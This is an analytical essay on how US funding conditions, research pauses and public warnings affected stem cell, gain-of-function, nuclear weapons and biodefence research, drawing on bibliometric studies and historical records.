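A voluntary pause works only if scientists agree to it. A government can pass a law to stop research that scientists want to continue, but if it already pays for the research, it can change the terms of its grants much faster. NIH did this in the 1970s with its recombinant DNA guidelines. The US government has since done the same for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any cell type in the body, and on engineered viruses.

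Politicians or officials limit what an agency may pay for, the agency writes those limits into its grants, and universities accept them along with the money. Scientists then have more at stake than the disputed experiment, because the same agency often pays for their staff and equipment.

A funding condition, unlike a ban, binds only those who take the money. Its effect therefore depends on whether scientists can find another funder and how much they want to do the work. The same condition can end a project at one university but only inconvenience a richer one.

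### The stem cell policy of August 2001

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos, and since 1995 Congress had barred federal money for research that did so. Thomson therefore used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Government lawyers later concluded that NIH could pay for research on the cells as long as someone else had paid to extract them. NIH invited proposals in August 2000 and planned to review them in March 2001, but the new Bush administration put the review on hold.

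In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could support research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that a laboratory keeps alive and dividing), but it could not pay for making or studying new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund that work.

The policy gave the field its first federal grants, but many scientists saw it as a restriction because NIH's earlier plans had led them to expect more. Most of the approved lines had grown on mouse cells, and the resulting contamination made them a poor basis for treatments. Scientists who kept a federal grant while studying newer lines with private money had to run two separate laboratories.

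### Measuring the shortfall

The policy came unusually close to allowing a clean measurement of its effect. Furman and colleagues started from a June 2001 NIH report that listed 110 important stem cell papers. Seventeen dealt with human embryonic stem cells, and 16 of those were in the citation database they used. They counted the later papers that cited these 16, reasoning that anyone who built on the discoveries would have to cite at least one. They then sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

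The comparison field was RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists pioneered both fields in 1998, and biologists considered them about equally important. Laboratories did not use both methods, so people who gave up on stem cells were unlikely to switch to RNA interference. The core RNA interference papers came from a list from a company that sold supplies for that research.

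The calculation is a difference-in-differences with an extra layer, because it compares American with foreign research as well as one field with another. If $S$ is the ratio of American to foreign citations of the stem cell papers, and $N$ is the same ratio for RNA interference, the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{S_{\text{after}}/S_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}/N_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the policy had no effect on America's position. Furman and colleagues also adjusted for the age of each paper, the calendar year and differences in how many citations papers attract.

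They summarise the result as American research running 35 to 40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Their simplest estimate is an average shortfall of 41% from 2002 to 2007. The shortfall fell from 59% in 2002–2003 to 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007, the last year of the data, they could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level.

The initial drop came surprisingly early. American output was already 51% short in 2001, although the policy came only in August and the study assumes that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty about NIH's plans after the presidential election. If they are right, laboratories reacted to the prospect of a restriction before they knew what it would be. A public warning might have the same effect. But the election was settled only in December 2000,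 so by the same assumption it should have affected few papers before the middle of 2001. Uncertainty after the election therefore seems insufficient to explain a shortfall of half for the whole year. The field was also only three years old, so there is little earlier data to show whether the two fields had followed similar trends.

The study also measures American output against foreign output, which the policy may itself have raised. Suppose the policy cut American output by 20% and led foreign laboratories to produce 20% more. The ratio of American to foreign output would fall to 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and the measured shortfall would be 33%. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil did tell one researcher that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance in the field. The 41% figure is therefore better evidence of how far the United States fell behind its rivals than of how much American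 research disappeared.

The choice of comparison field also matters. Furman and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery when they compared the core papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals. When they used research on animal and adult stem cells instead, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because researchers could easily move from embryonic cells to the other kinds. However, such moves would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look bigger, so they cannot explain the smaller one. The dispute may have hurt American stem cell research of every kind, in which case RNA interference is the better comparison. Alternatively, the United States may have been losing ground in stem cells for unrelated reasons, in which case 41% is too high.

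### How American stem cell research recovered

The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 highest-ranked American universities, compared with 46% at other American institutions. The top 25 fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only partly.

Private money is the most likely reason. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its work on embryonic cells physically separate from anything federally funded. Furman and colleagues could not get exact figures but think private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy. Donors could match the federal contribution because it was small, about $24 million in 2005. They would have found it much harder to replace federal funding for cancer research, which was billions of dollars a year.

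Scientists could also work with colleagues in countries that had looser rules. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most. The number that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 and then showed no further effect.

New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005, more than a year after the recovery began, so state money cannot have started the recovery, though it probably helped sustain it. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, including California and Massachusetts, with states that never did. Publications in the two groups followed similar paths until about 2007, then rose steeply in the states that funded the research and declined in the others. The states that funded the research often had strong biology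 already, so the money does not necessarily explain the whole difference.

### A study that found no overall effect

Vakili and colleagues concluded that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research on human embryonic stem cells. They counted 1,847 papers about the cells from 1999 to 2010 and looked at where the authors worked. They then compared each country's share of these papers with its share of other fields. They sorted foreign countries into "constrained" ones, where the research was typically illegal, and "flexible" ones.

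| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The American share is as high in the controversial field as in the other two, which seems to contradict a shortfall of 35 to 40%. The timing of the papers explains most of this. Furman and colleagues found that the shortfall was deepest in the first five years after Thomson's discovery and that a recovery followed. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers, about 2%, appeared in those years, so the total for the decade mostly reflects the recovery. Even if Americans had published nothing in those five years, their share for the whole period would hardly have changed.

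The two studies also counted different things. The 16 core papers in the earlier study were each cited about 32 times a year on average, or roughly 500 times a year in total, which is far more than the number of papers about human embryonic stem cells in the early years. Many of the citing papers must have mentioned the cells without using them, so part of the measured shortfall may be in reviews, commentary or related research.

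Both studies are consistent with a serious setback of about three years, while the field was tiny, and a nearly complete recovery by 2007. The importance of the setback depends on how much the later work needed the early work, which neither study measured. Few papers were lost, but they would have come at a stage when one new method can change what every other laboratory does.

The table also allows a rough comparison between a funding condition and a ban. Countries that typically made the research illegal, such as Germany, had 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. Their share of stem cell papers was less than half of what their general strength in biology would suggest, while the American share showed no such gap. This evidence is only suggestive, since countries that ban such research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. But it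 fits the expectation that scientists can get around a condition on one source of money much more easily than a law.

The American policy did have a lasting effect on the research it targeted. In another study, Moon and Cho found that American scientists did about 6% less of the work on creating new cell lines, relative to their performance in the field as a whole. Countries with more flexible policies did more of it, particularly between 2002 and 2005. Because this work made up less than a tenth of the field, the loss barely affected the totals. American scientists also did much of this work jointly with laboratories abroad, and almost 30% of all American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author.

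### Why embryos are a poor stand-in for danger

The stem cell dispute was about the moral status of embryos. Bush spoke of "vast ethical mine fields", and opponents objected to destroying embryos, regardless of what the cells might later do. The episode is therefore good evidence about funding rules but much weaker evidence about warnings of harm.

The difference affects how scientists respond. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to evade a restriction most when they find the field exciting, can get other money and disagree with the reason for the restriction. All three were true of stem cells. When a restriction follows a warning about danger, some of the scientists involved may believe the warning, as Berg's colleagues did in 1974, and so have less reason to look for a way round the rule.

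Other funders may respond differently too. Donors and state governments paid for stem cell research because they hoped for cures and thought the federal government was wrong. A foundation asked to fund work on making a flu virus more contagious would have to consider the damage to its reputation if the virus escaped. For both reasons, a funding rule based on danger might reduce research more than the stem cell policy did, even if the two were worded identically.

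### The virus funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but the controversy is about experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say these experiments show which natural viruses are closest to causing a pandemic, while critics say an accident during the research could start a pandemic.

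In October 2014, less than two years after flu researchers ended their own voluntary pause, the US government paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The U.S. government (2014) gave that year's safety incidents at federal laboratories as its reason. Those accidents probably help explain the timing, but scientists had been warning about the experiments since at least 2012, and their warnings probably help explain why officials singled out this research.

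The pause was narrower than is often assumed. It did not cover studies of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the virus more dangerous. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes could continue. Among projects already under way, the government stopped those done under contract but could only ask scientists with grants to pause. Agency heads could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

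NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge. The number later reached 21, and NIH let ten of those continue as exceptions, so the pause held back about half of them.

The funding pause also lasted much longer than planned. Officials had designed a review to take twelve months. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page risk assessment and delivered its final advice in June 2016, but NIH did not lift the pause until December 2017, more than three years after it began. The earlier voluntary flu pause had also overrun.

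The pause postponed the most dangerous step in some of the research, but preparation for it continued. According to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, Kawaoka's group spent the pause looking for mutations that help bird flu's copying machinery work in mammalian cells. The group did this without live virus. Once the pause ended, Kawaoka planned to propose putting the mutations into viruses to see how they affected replication.

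The review system that replaced the pause had eight criteria, one of which required applicants to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for stricter control, told CIDRAP that this criterion could be easy to satisfy. A scientist who asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets can always say that only the dangerous experiment will settle it. Lipsitch doubted that answers about one strain were very useful, because every natural strain is different. Such a condition may therefore change how scientists phrase their questions more than which experiments they do.

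### The broader rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), cited COVID-19 as evidence of the risk. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, a much wider scope than the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus. An experiment counted as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven listed outcomes, among them resistance to useful drugs, the ability to infect new hosts and the re-creation of extinct agents.

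In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no requests for exceptions, and it gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their own projects. It had already stopped taking applications for such work.

The suspensions soon reached laboratories that had no part in the flu controversy. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. A letter from NIH's deputy director listed 172 more for possible suspension. The wide definition helps explain the tuberculosis suspensions, since scientists who study drug resistance in the disease may need to work with resistant bacteria.

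The length of the list depended heavily on who applied the definition. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's leadership considered the removals improper and ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. As a result, many of the suspended projects were ones that government specialists did not consider dangerous.

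Microbiologists complained that the suspensions went too far. The American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2025), told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions hampered work on treatments and diagnostic tests. Critics of gain-of-function research had the opposite complaint. In September 2025 the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for new rules had passed without a policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. Both complaints could be right, because officials searching for dangerous grants in a hurry can easily suspend harmless ones and miss some that matter.

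The permanent policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body must review any project that might produce one of the listed outcomes, to confirm that it will not become dangerous work.

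| | 2014 pause | 2025 order | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any harmful biological agent, including mirror organisms |
| Federal money | No new funding; contracts stopped; grant holders asked to pause | Ended in some foreign countries; suspended at home | None for dangerous work; review for borderline projects |
| Exceptions | Urgent health or security needs | NIH accepted no requests | Faster review of borderline projects in emergencies or for national security |
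| Still possible | Work on natural viruses and isolated genes; computer modelling | Work without federal money | Most purely computational work; work without federal money |

Scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024, and within twenty months the US government had ruled out federal money for making mirror organisms. The rule appears in a footnote that does not describe the warning, but the idea very likely came from it. The rule disrupted little research, because nobody was close to making such an organism. Of all the biological cases, this one moved fastest from a scientific warning to a binding rule, although the rule was a small part of a policy that had other causes.

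The 2026 policy also puts more pressure on universities than the stem cell policy did. In 2001 a university could build a second laboratory with private money and continue the research there. Under the new policy, a university with federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded work that meets them to the government every year. If one of its scientists breaks the rules on a federal project, the whole institution could lose its current federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Privately funded experiments remain legal, but a university with hundreds of federal grants has good reason to discourage even work that only comes close to meeting the definitions.

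The policy mostly doesn't cover companies and private institutes that take no federal money. The U.S. government acknowledged that stopping all such research would require a new law, and left that question to a working group. Almost everyone may also still do design work on a computer, including designing new biological agents, but the rules apply once a federally funded scientist plans to make one.

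The policy did not immediately end the suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice of 28 July 2026, kept the projects flagged in 2025 paused until the agency had set its own requirements. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. A project suspended in the summer of 2025 had thus already lost a year, even if reviewers later found nothing wrong with it.

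### What the virus rules did to research

The official documents and news reports on these rules count projects and awards. These counts show how many laboratories a rule affected, but not how many experiments scientists abandoned, postponed or did differently. There is good evidence that particular experiments stopped, but very little on whether scientists learned less about flu or coronaviruses as a result.

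A study like the one on stem cells would be hard to do for engineered viruses. The 2014 pause affected about twenty projects, and a group that small publishes too few papers to distinguish a moderate fall from ordinary variation. Other virus research would be the natural comparison group, but blocked scientists were most likely to move into it. Two years after the pause ended, COVID-19 brought so much money and so many people into coronavirus research that any sign of a slow recovery would be hidden. The 2025 suspensions reached more laboratories and began on a clear date, so they may eventually allow a better estimate.

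The closest evidence comes from scientists' own accounts. By the time the pause ended in 2017, Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, had seen colleagues' work stall while they spent a lot of time justifying it. Such delays and extra work would affect projects that were eventually approved as well as those that were not.

Vague rules may also discourage research they do not forbid. The 2026 policy requires scientists to state in writing whether a proposed project could count as dangerous, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered no. A cautious scientist would therefore avoid work that comes close to the definition. A digest of press coverage, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the government meant to "put a chill"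 on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, thought the wording could prove too permissive or too restrictive. The policy was only weeks old when they commented, so both were predicting its effects.

### Researchers who censor themselves

Scientists may change their plans even when they lose no money. In 2003 conservative activists and some members of Congress attacked a list of NIH grants, many for research on sexual behaviour and HIV, as a waste of taxpayers' money. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82, and published the results in *The Chilling Effect* (2008).

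About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. About a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. Four respondents had moved to more secure jobs. Roughly one in ten said the attacks had made them more determined to finish and publicise the work.

These answers are more relevant to public warnings than the stem cell results in one respect, because the scientists were responding to criticism and not to a new rule, but they are weaker evidence in other respects. Kempner had no comparison group of similar scientists whom nobody had attacked, people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, and a scientist can drop a topic without publishing less. The critics also named individual scientists and called their work worthless or immoral. A warning that a whole technology is dangerous is less personal, and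 could make the work seem more important.

The two most common reactions are to drop the topic and to reword the grant application. A field loses the work of a scientist who drops a topic, but one who rewords an application may go on to do exactly the same experiments. Searching grant titles for controversial words would show a decline in both cases.

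## When warnings bring more money: atomic weapons and biodefence

The US government's rules on stem cells and engineered viruses reduced research funding, but fear of a technology can also increase it. Anyone who warns that a technology could kill huge numbers of people also implies that it is powerful, and a government with enemies may want to get it before they do. Some critics similarly claim that warnings about AI helped lead to the founding of AI companies.

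A warning brings more money only if officials believe that the weapon could exist soon enough to matter and that their own restraint would not stop a rival. American officials took about two years to accept that an atomic bomb was practical, and spent very little until then.

### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and release a great deal of energy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account from 1945, most of the early concern about a bomb in the United States came from a small group of mostly foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard. That spring the group asked other physicists to stop publishing results on fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, and most papers kept appearing for about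 another year. Unlike the biologists who paused their work in 1974, Szilard's group wanted to do more experiments and keep the results secret.

They needed support for that. When the US Navy was approached in March 1939, it asked only to be kept informed. In July Szilard and a fellow physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. The letter was private, so public alarm played no part in what followed. Roosevelt took more than two months to meet Alexander Sachs, the economist who presented the case to him, according to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee on uranium.

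The committee reported within two weeks. It mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. In February 1940 the army and navy provided $6,000. In June a group of scientists recommended seeking about $140,000, and in November Columbia University received the first research contract, for $40,000. By November 1941, more than two years after the letter, the government had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000. Smyth points out that the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had an approved budget of several million dollars by then.

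Officials had reason to fear Germany. In April 1940 the committee heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been reserved for uranium research, but it made no definite recommendation because it was waiting for measurements on graphite. The bigger obstacle was doubt that a bomb would work in time. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Enrico Fermi, who was leading the graphite experiments with Szilard, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In a May 1941 review, the physicist Arthur Compton gave no definite date for a bomb but expected none before 1945. Atomic Archive reports that this did not persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, that uranium would be useful in a war that might start soon.

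British scientists changed Bush's mind. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had worked out how a bomb might be made and feared that German scientists might be thinking along the same lines. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes how they wrote to warn the British government. Their memorandum also argued on technical grounds that a bomb was feasible. A British committee, known as MAUD, studied the question and concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. Bush took this conclusion to Roosevelt that autumn, and in December the US government decided to enlarge the programme. Officials told the uranium scientists about the reorganisation just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack cannot have caused it.

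Historians disagree about how much the Einstein letter mattered. The Atomic Heritage Foundation has "no doubt" that it was vital, since Roosevelt quickly set up the committee. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. If matters had stayed there, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. He says the letter became so famous because the government slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's report after the war, which helped to justify the bomb by associating it with a well-known pacifist.

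The spending record supports Wellerstein. Even Einstein's warning about Nazi Germany brought in just $6,000 in its first year, and large sums followed only once officials had good technical reasons to think that a bomb would work. The letter may still have saved some time, because the early money paid for graphite measurements that the later programme needed.

### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, responded by reviewing its whole programme, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. It asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen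 bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They thought American restraint could set an example, and that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They expected that the United States could detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

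Three of the five commissioners also opposed developing the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Truman overruled them. On 31 January 1950, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, he announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, so that the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. The New York Review of Books reports that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton device at Bikini Atoll. It released roughly 700 times as much energy as the first atomic test, within the 100- to 1,000-fold range the committee had feared.

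The committee's report shows how a warning can also support the case for building a weapon. To explain the danger, the committee had to say what the bomb could do. It told the government that the bomb's power had no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Officials who feared the Soviet Union more than the bomb could find much of their argument for building it in the report.

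The warning did not cause the programme. The committee was responding to an existing proposal, which the Soviet explosion had made urgent. Truman would very probably have approved it without the report, perhaps sooner, since three months passed between the committee's advice and his announcement. The scientists failed to stop the bomb, but there is no good evidence that they sped it up. Their report was also secret, so we can learn little from it about what a public campaign might have achieved.

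In the same report, the committee urged the commission to look urgently at expanding production of material for atomic bombs, to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons, and to build a new source of neutrons, partly for making plutonium. The nuclear budget would probably have grown even if Truman had followed the committee's advice completely.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The public took part in the dispute over nuclear testing. Fallout from a 1954 test at Bikini sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Over the next few years, thousands of scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition against testing, and campaigners warned that radioactive material from tests was getting into milk and children's bones.

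The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them to go on testing underground. Yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* make it possible to compare the nine years before 1963 with the nine years after it:

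| | 1954–62, atmosphere or water | 1954–62, underground | 1964–72, atmosphere | 1964–72, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 169 | 88 | 0 | 365 |
| Soviet Union | 211 | 2 | 0 | 157 |
| Britain | 18 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France and China (did not sign) | 4 | 2 | 44 | 9 |

The three countries that signed went from 398 tests in the open to none, but their total rose slightly, from 490 to 525. The treaty ended the practice that people had warned about, but weapons development continued. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* says that countries used nuclear tests to prove new warhead designs and make increasingly sophisticated weapons, and American underground testing lasted until 1992.

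The size of the change depends on which years are compared. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962 and 60 in 1964, a fall of two thirds. This overstates the drop from the normal pace, because the United States tested unusually often in 1962 and early 1963 in expectation of a ban, as Norris and Cochran (1994) explain in *United States Nuclear Tests*. Using nine years reduces this problem, but those years include almost three in which the three countries did not test at all. Norris and Cochran's averages for the United States are 19 tests a year in the 1950s, 43 in the 1960s and 23 in the 1970s. None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the treaty, and testing might have grown faster still.

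The ban probably did restrict some work. American tests in the atmosphere and under water released about 141 megatons, averaging some 650 kilotons each, while underground tests averaged less than 50 kilotons. Designers could no longer easily test the largest bombs at full power, although the armed forces were also coming to prefer smaller warheads that fitted on missiles. The Soviet Union, which had almost no experience of testing underground, carried out nine tests in 1964 and did not pass twenty a year until the early 1970s. Its designers may have lost some time while they learned to test underground.

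The United States had much less to lose, since it had carried out 116 underground tests before it signed. This helps explain why a ban on fallout was politically possible when a ban on all testing was not. The two sides also could not agree on how to check for secret underground tests, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a strong reason to want some agreement. The fallout warnings may therefore have been less decisive than the treaty's terms suggest, although they did make open-air testing unpopular, which probably made it easier for governments to give up.

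### Anthrax, Ebola and the laws of 2001 and 2002

Fear of biological weapons brought in much more money, much faster, than the Einstein letter did. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

Specialists had worried about bioterrorism for years before that. In 1995 a man with links to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using a faked letterhead, and no law prevented him from owning them. The case led to an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). From 1997, laboratories that sent or received them had to register with the government.

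After the anthrax letters, Congress passed two stricter laws:

- The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism. It also made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess any biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research.
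- The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 made every laboratory that held select agents register, whether or not it shipped them. It also required security measures, government inspections and background checks on everyone with access.

Unlike the later conditions on gain-of-function grants, these laws applied to privately funded laboratories as well.

Meanwhile, federal spending on research related to biological weapons rose from about $583 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $3 billion in fiscal 2007, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most research on infections, sought $1.4 billion for biodefence in 2003, $1.2 billion more than the year before, according to The Scientist. The 2001 budget was set before the anthrax letters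 were sent, so the attack, rather than the earlier warnings, evidently persuaded Congress to spend this much.

### More papers, at a higher price

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether the two laws had harmed American research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and used author lists to see who worked with whom. For comparison, they chose *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent. They also looked up research funding in two federal databases and interviewed scientists by telephone.

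Many of the predicted harms did not appear. The field appeared to grow after 2002, judging by papers per year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors. Some well-known scientists announced that they were giving up select agents rather than comply, but there was no mass exodus, according to CMU Portugal's report on the study (2010). More organisations joined the research, and it did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens. Authors entered and left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

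The results on foreign collaboration were mixed. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This is puzzling if the restrictions on dangerous material caused the decline, because research without such material should have been the easiest to share. American scientists also stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others.

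The largest change was in the number of papers per million dollars of American funding. The last two columns follow from the first two:

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

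Dias and colleagues describe this as a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so part of the increase must have had causes that affected microbiology in general. After adjusting for this, the increase was about 1.5-fold for Ebola and 3.7-fold for anthrax. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the researchers could not match particular grants to particular papers, so these figures are rough.

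At the new cost per paper, American anthrax research needed almost six times as much money to produce as many papers as before. The field still grew, because fear had raised the budget by an even larger factor.

### Whether the money explains the higher cost

One objection is that a sudden increase in funding would lower the number of papers per dollar even if no law had changed. Laboratories have to hire and train people, and they publish results years after they receive the money. Some of the money may also go to weaker proposals or to vaccine development, which can be expensive and produce few papers. If funding rose tenfold and the number of papers doubled, each paper would cost five times as much.

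The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not resolve this objection, because *Klebsiella* research was unaffected by both the new rules and the surge in biodefence money. The comparison can control only for causes that affected all three fields. Morse mentions one of these, which is that universities increasingly make scientists pay their own salaries out of grants. He also mentions the cost of keeping animals in high-security laboratories, which would affect research on anthrax and Ebola much more than research on *Klebsiella*. Morse is not a neutral critic, since he helped lead the committee that drew up the original select agent rules, but his objection is a good one. A better test would use a pathogen that attracted biodefence money but was not on the select agent list.

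New buildings are probably only a small part of the explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put construction of high-security laboratories at over $1.7 billion out of nearly $17 billion, or about a tenth. If construction took the same share of anthrax funding, excluding it would raise the later figure from 3 papers per million dollars to about 3.3.

The difference between anthrax and Ebola somewhat supports the objection. The same laws covered both, but the cost of an anthrax paper rose far more. Anthrax was the weapon in the 2001 attack, which made it an obvious place to spend new money. However, scientists already studied live Ebola virus only in laboratories with the highest level of containment, so the new security rules may have changed their work less.

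Scientists' accounts show that the rules caused delays and extra costs. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, reports that Nancy Connell had $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, but could not use it as planned while she waited almost three years for the strain she needed. Grant interviewed Lisa Hensley, an Ebola researcher at an army laboratory, for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. In 1998 she had waited about a month for permission to enter the laboratory's highest-security area, but by 2010 new staff needed six to nine months of checks before they could start training in a less secure one. Some of the delay came from the army's own rules, which went further than the two laws. In a survey in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades.

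Some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's authors, that paperwork made their work take twice as long. If that were true of everyone, staff costs would roughly double, which could account for the whole increase for Ebola after adjusting for the general rise in costs, but only about half of the increase for anthrax. Security equipment and guards would explain some of the rest, and the surge in funding and a shift to more expensive kinds of research probably explain much of it. The rules almost certainly made research less efficient, but by less than the fivefold figure suggests.

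In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter in *Science* arguing that the biodefence boom had diverted resources from other research. NIAID, the infectious disease institute at NIH, replied in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefence programme. If so, fear mostly brought in new money at first. It may still have drawn scientists away from ordinary diseases later, because they could see that biodefence had grants.

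The boom also gave more people a reason to work with dangerous pathogens. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 registered facilities had permission to handle select agents. By then, investigators had concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a US government laboratory.

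## Nuclear power: fear, accidents and the cost of building

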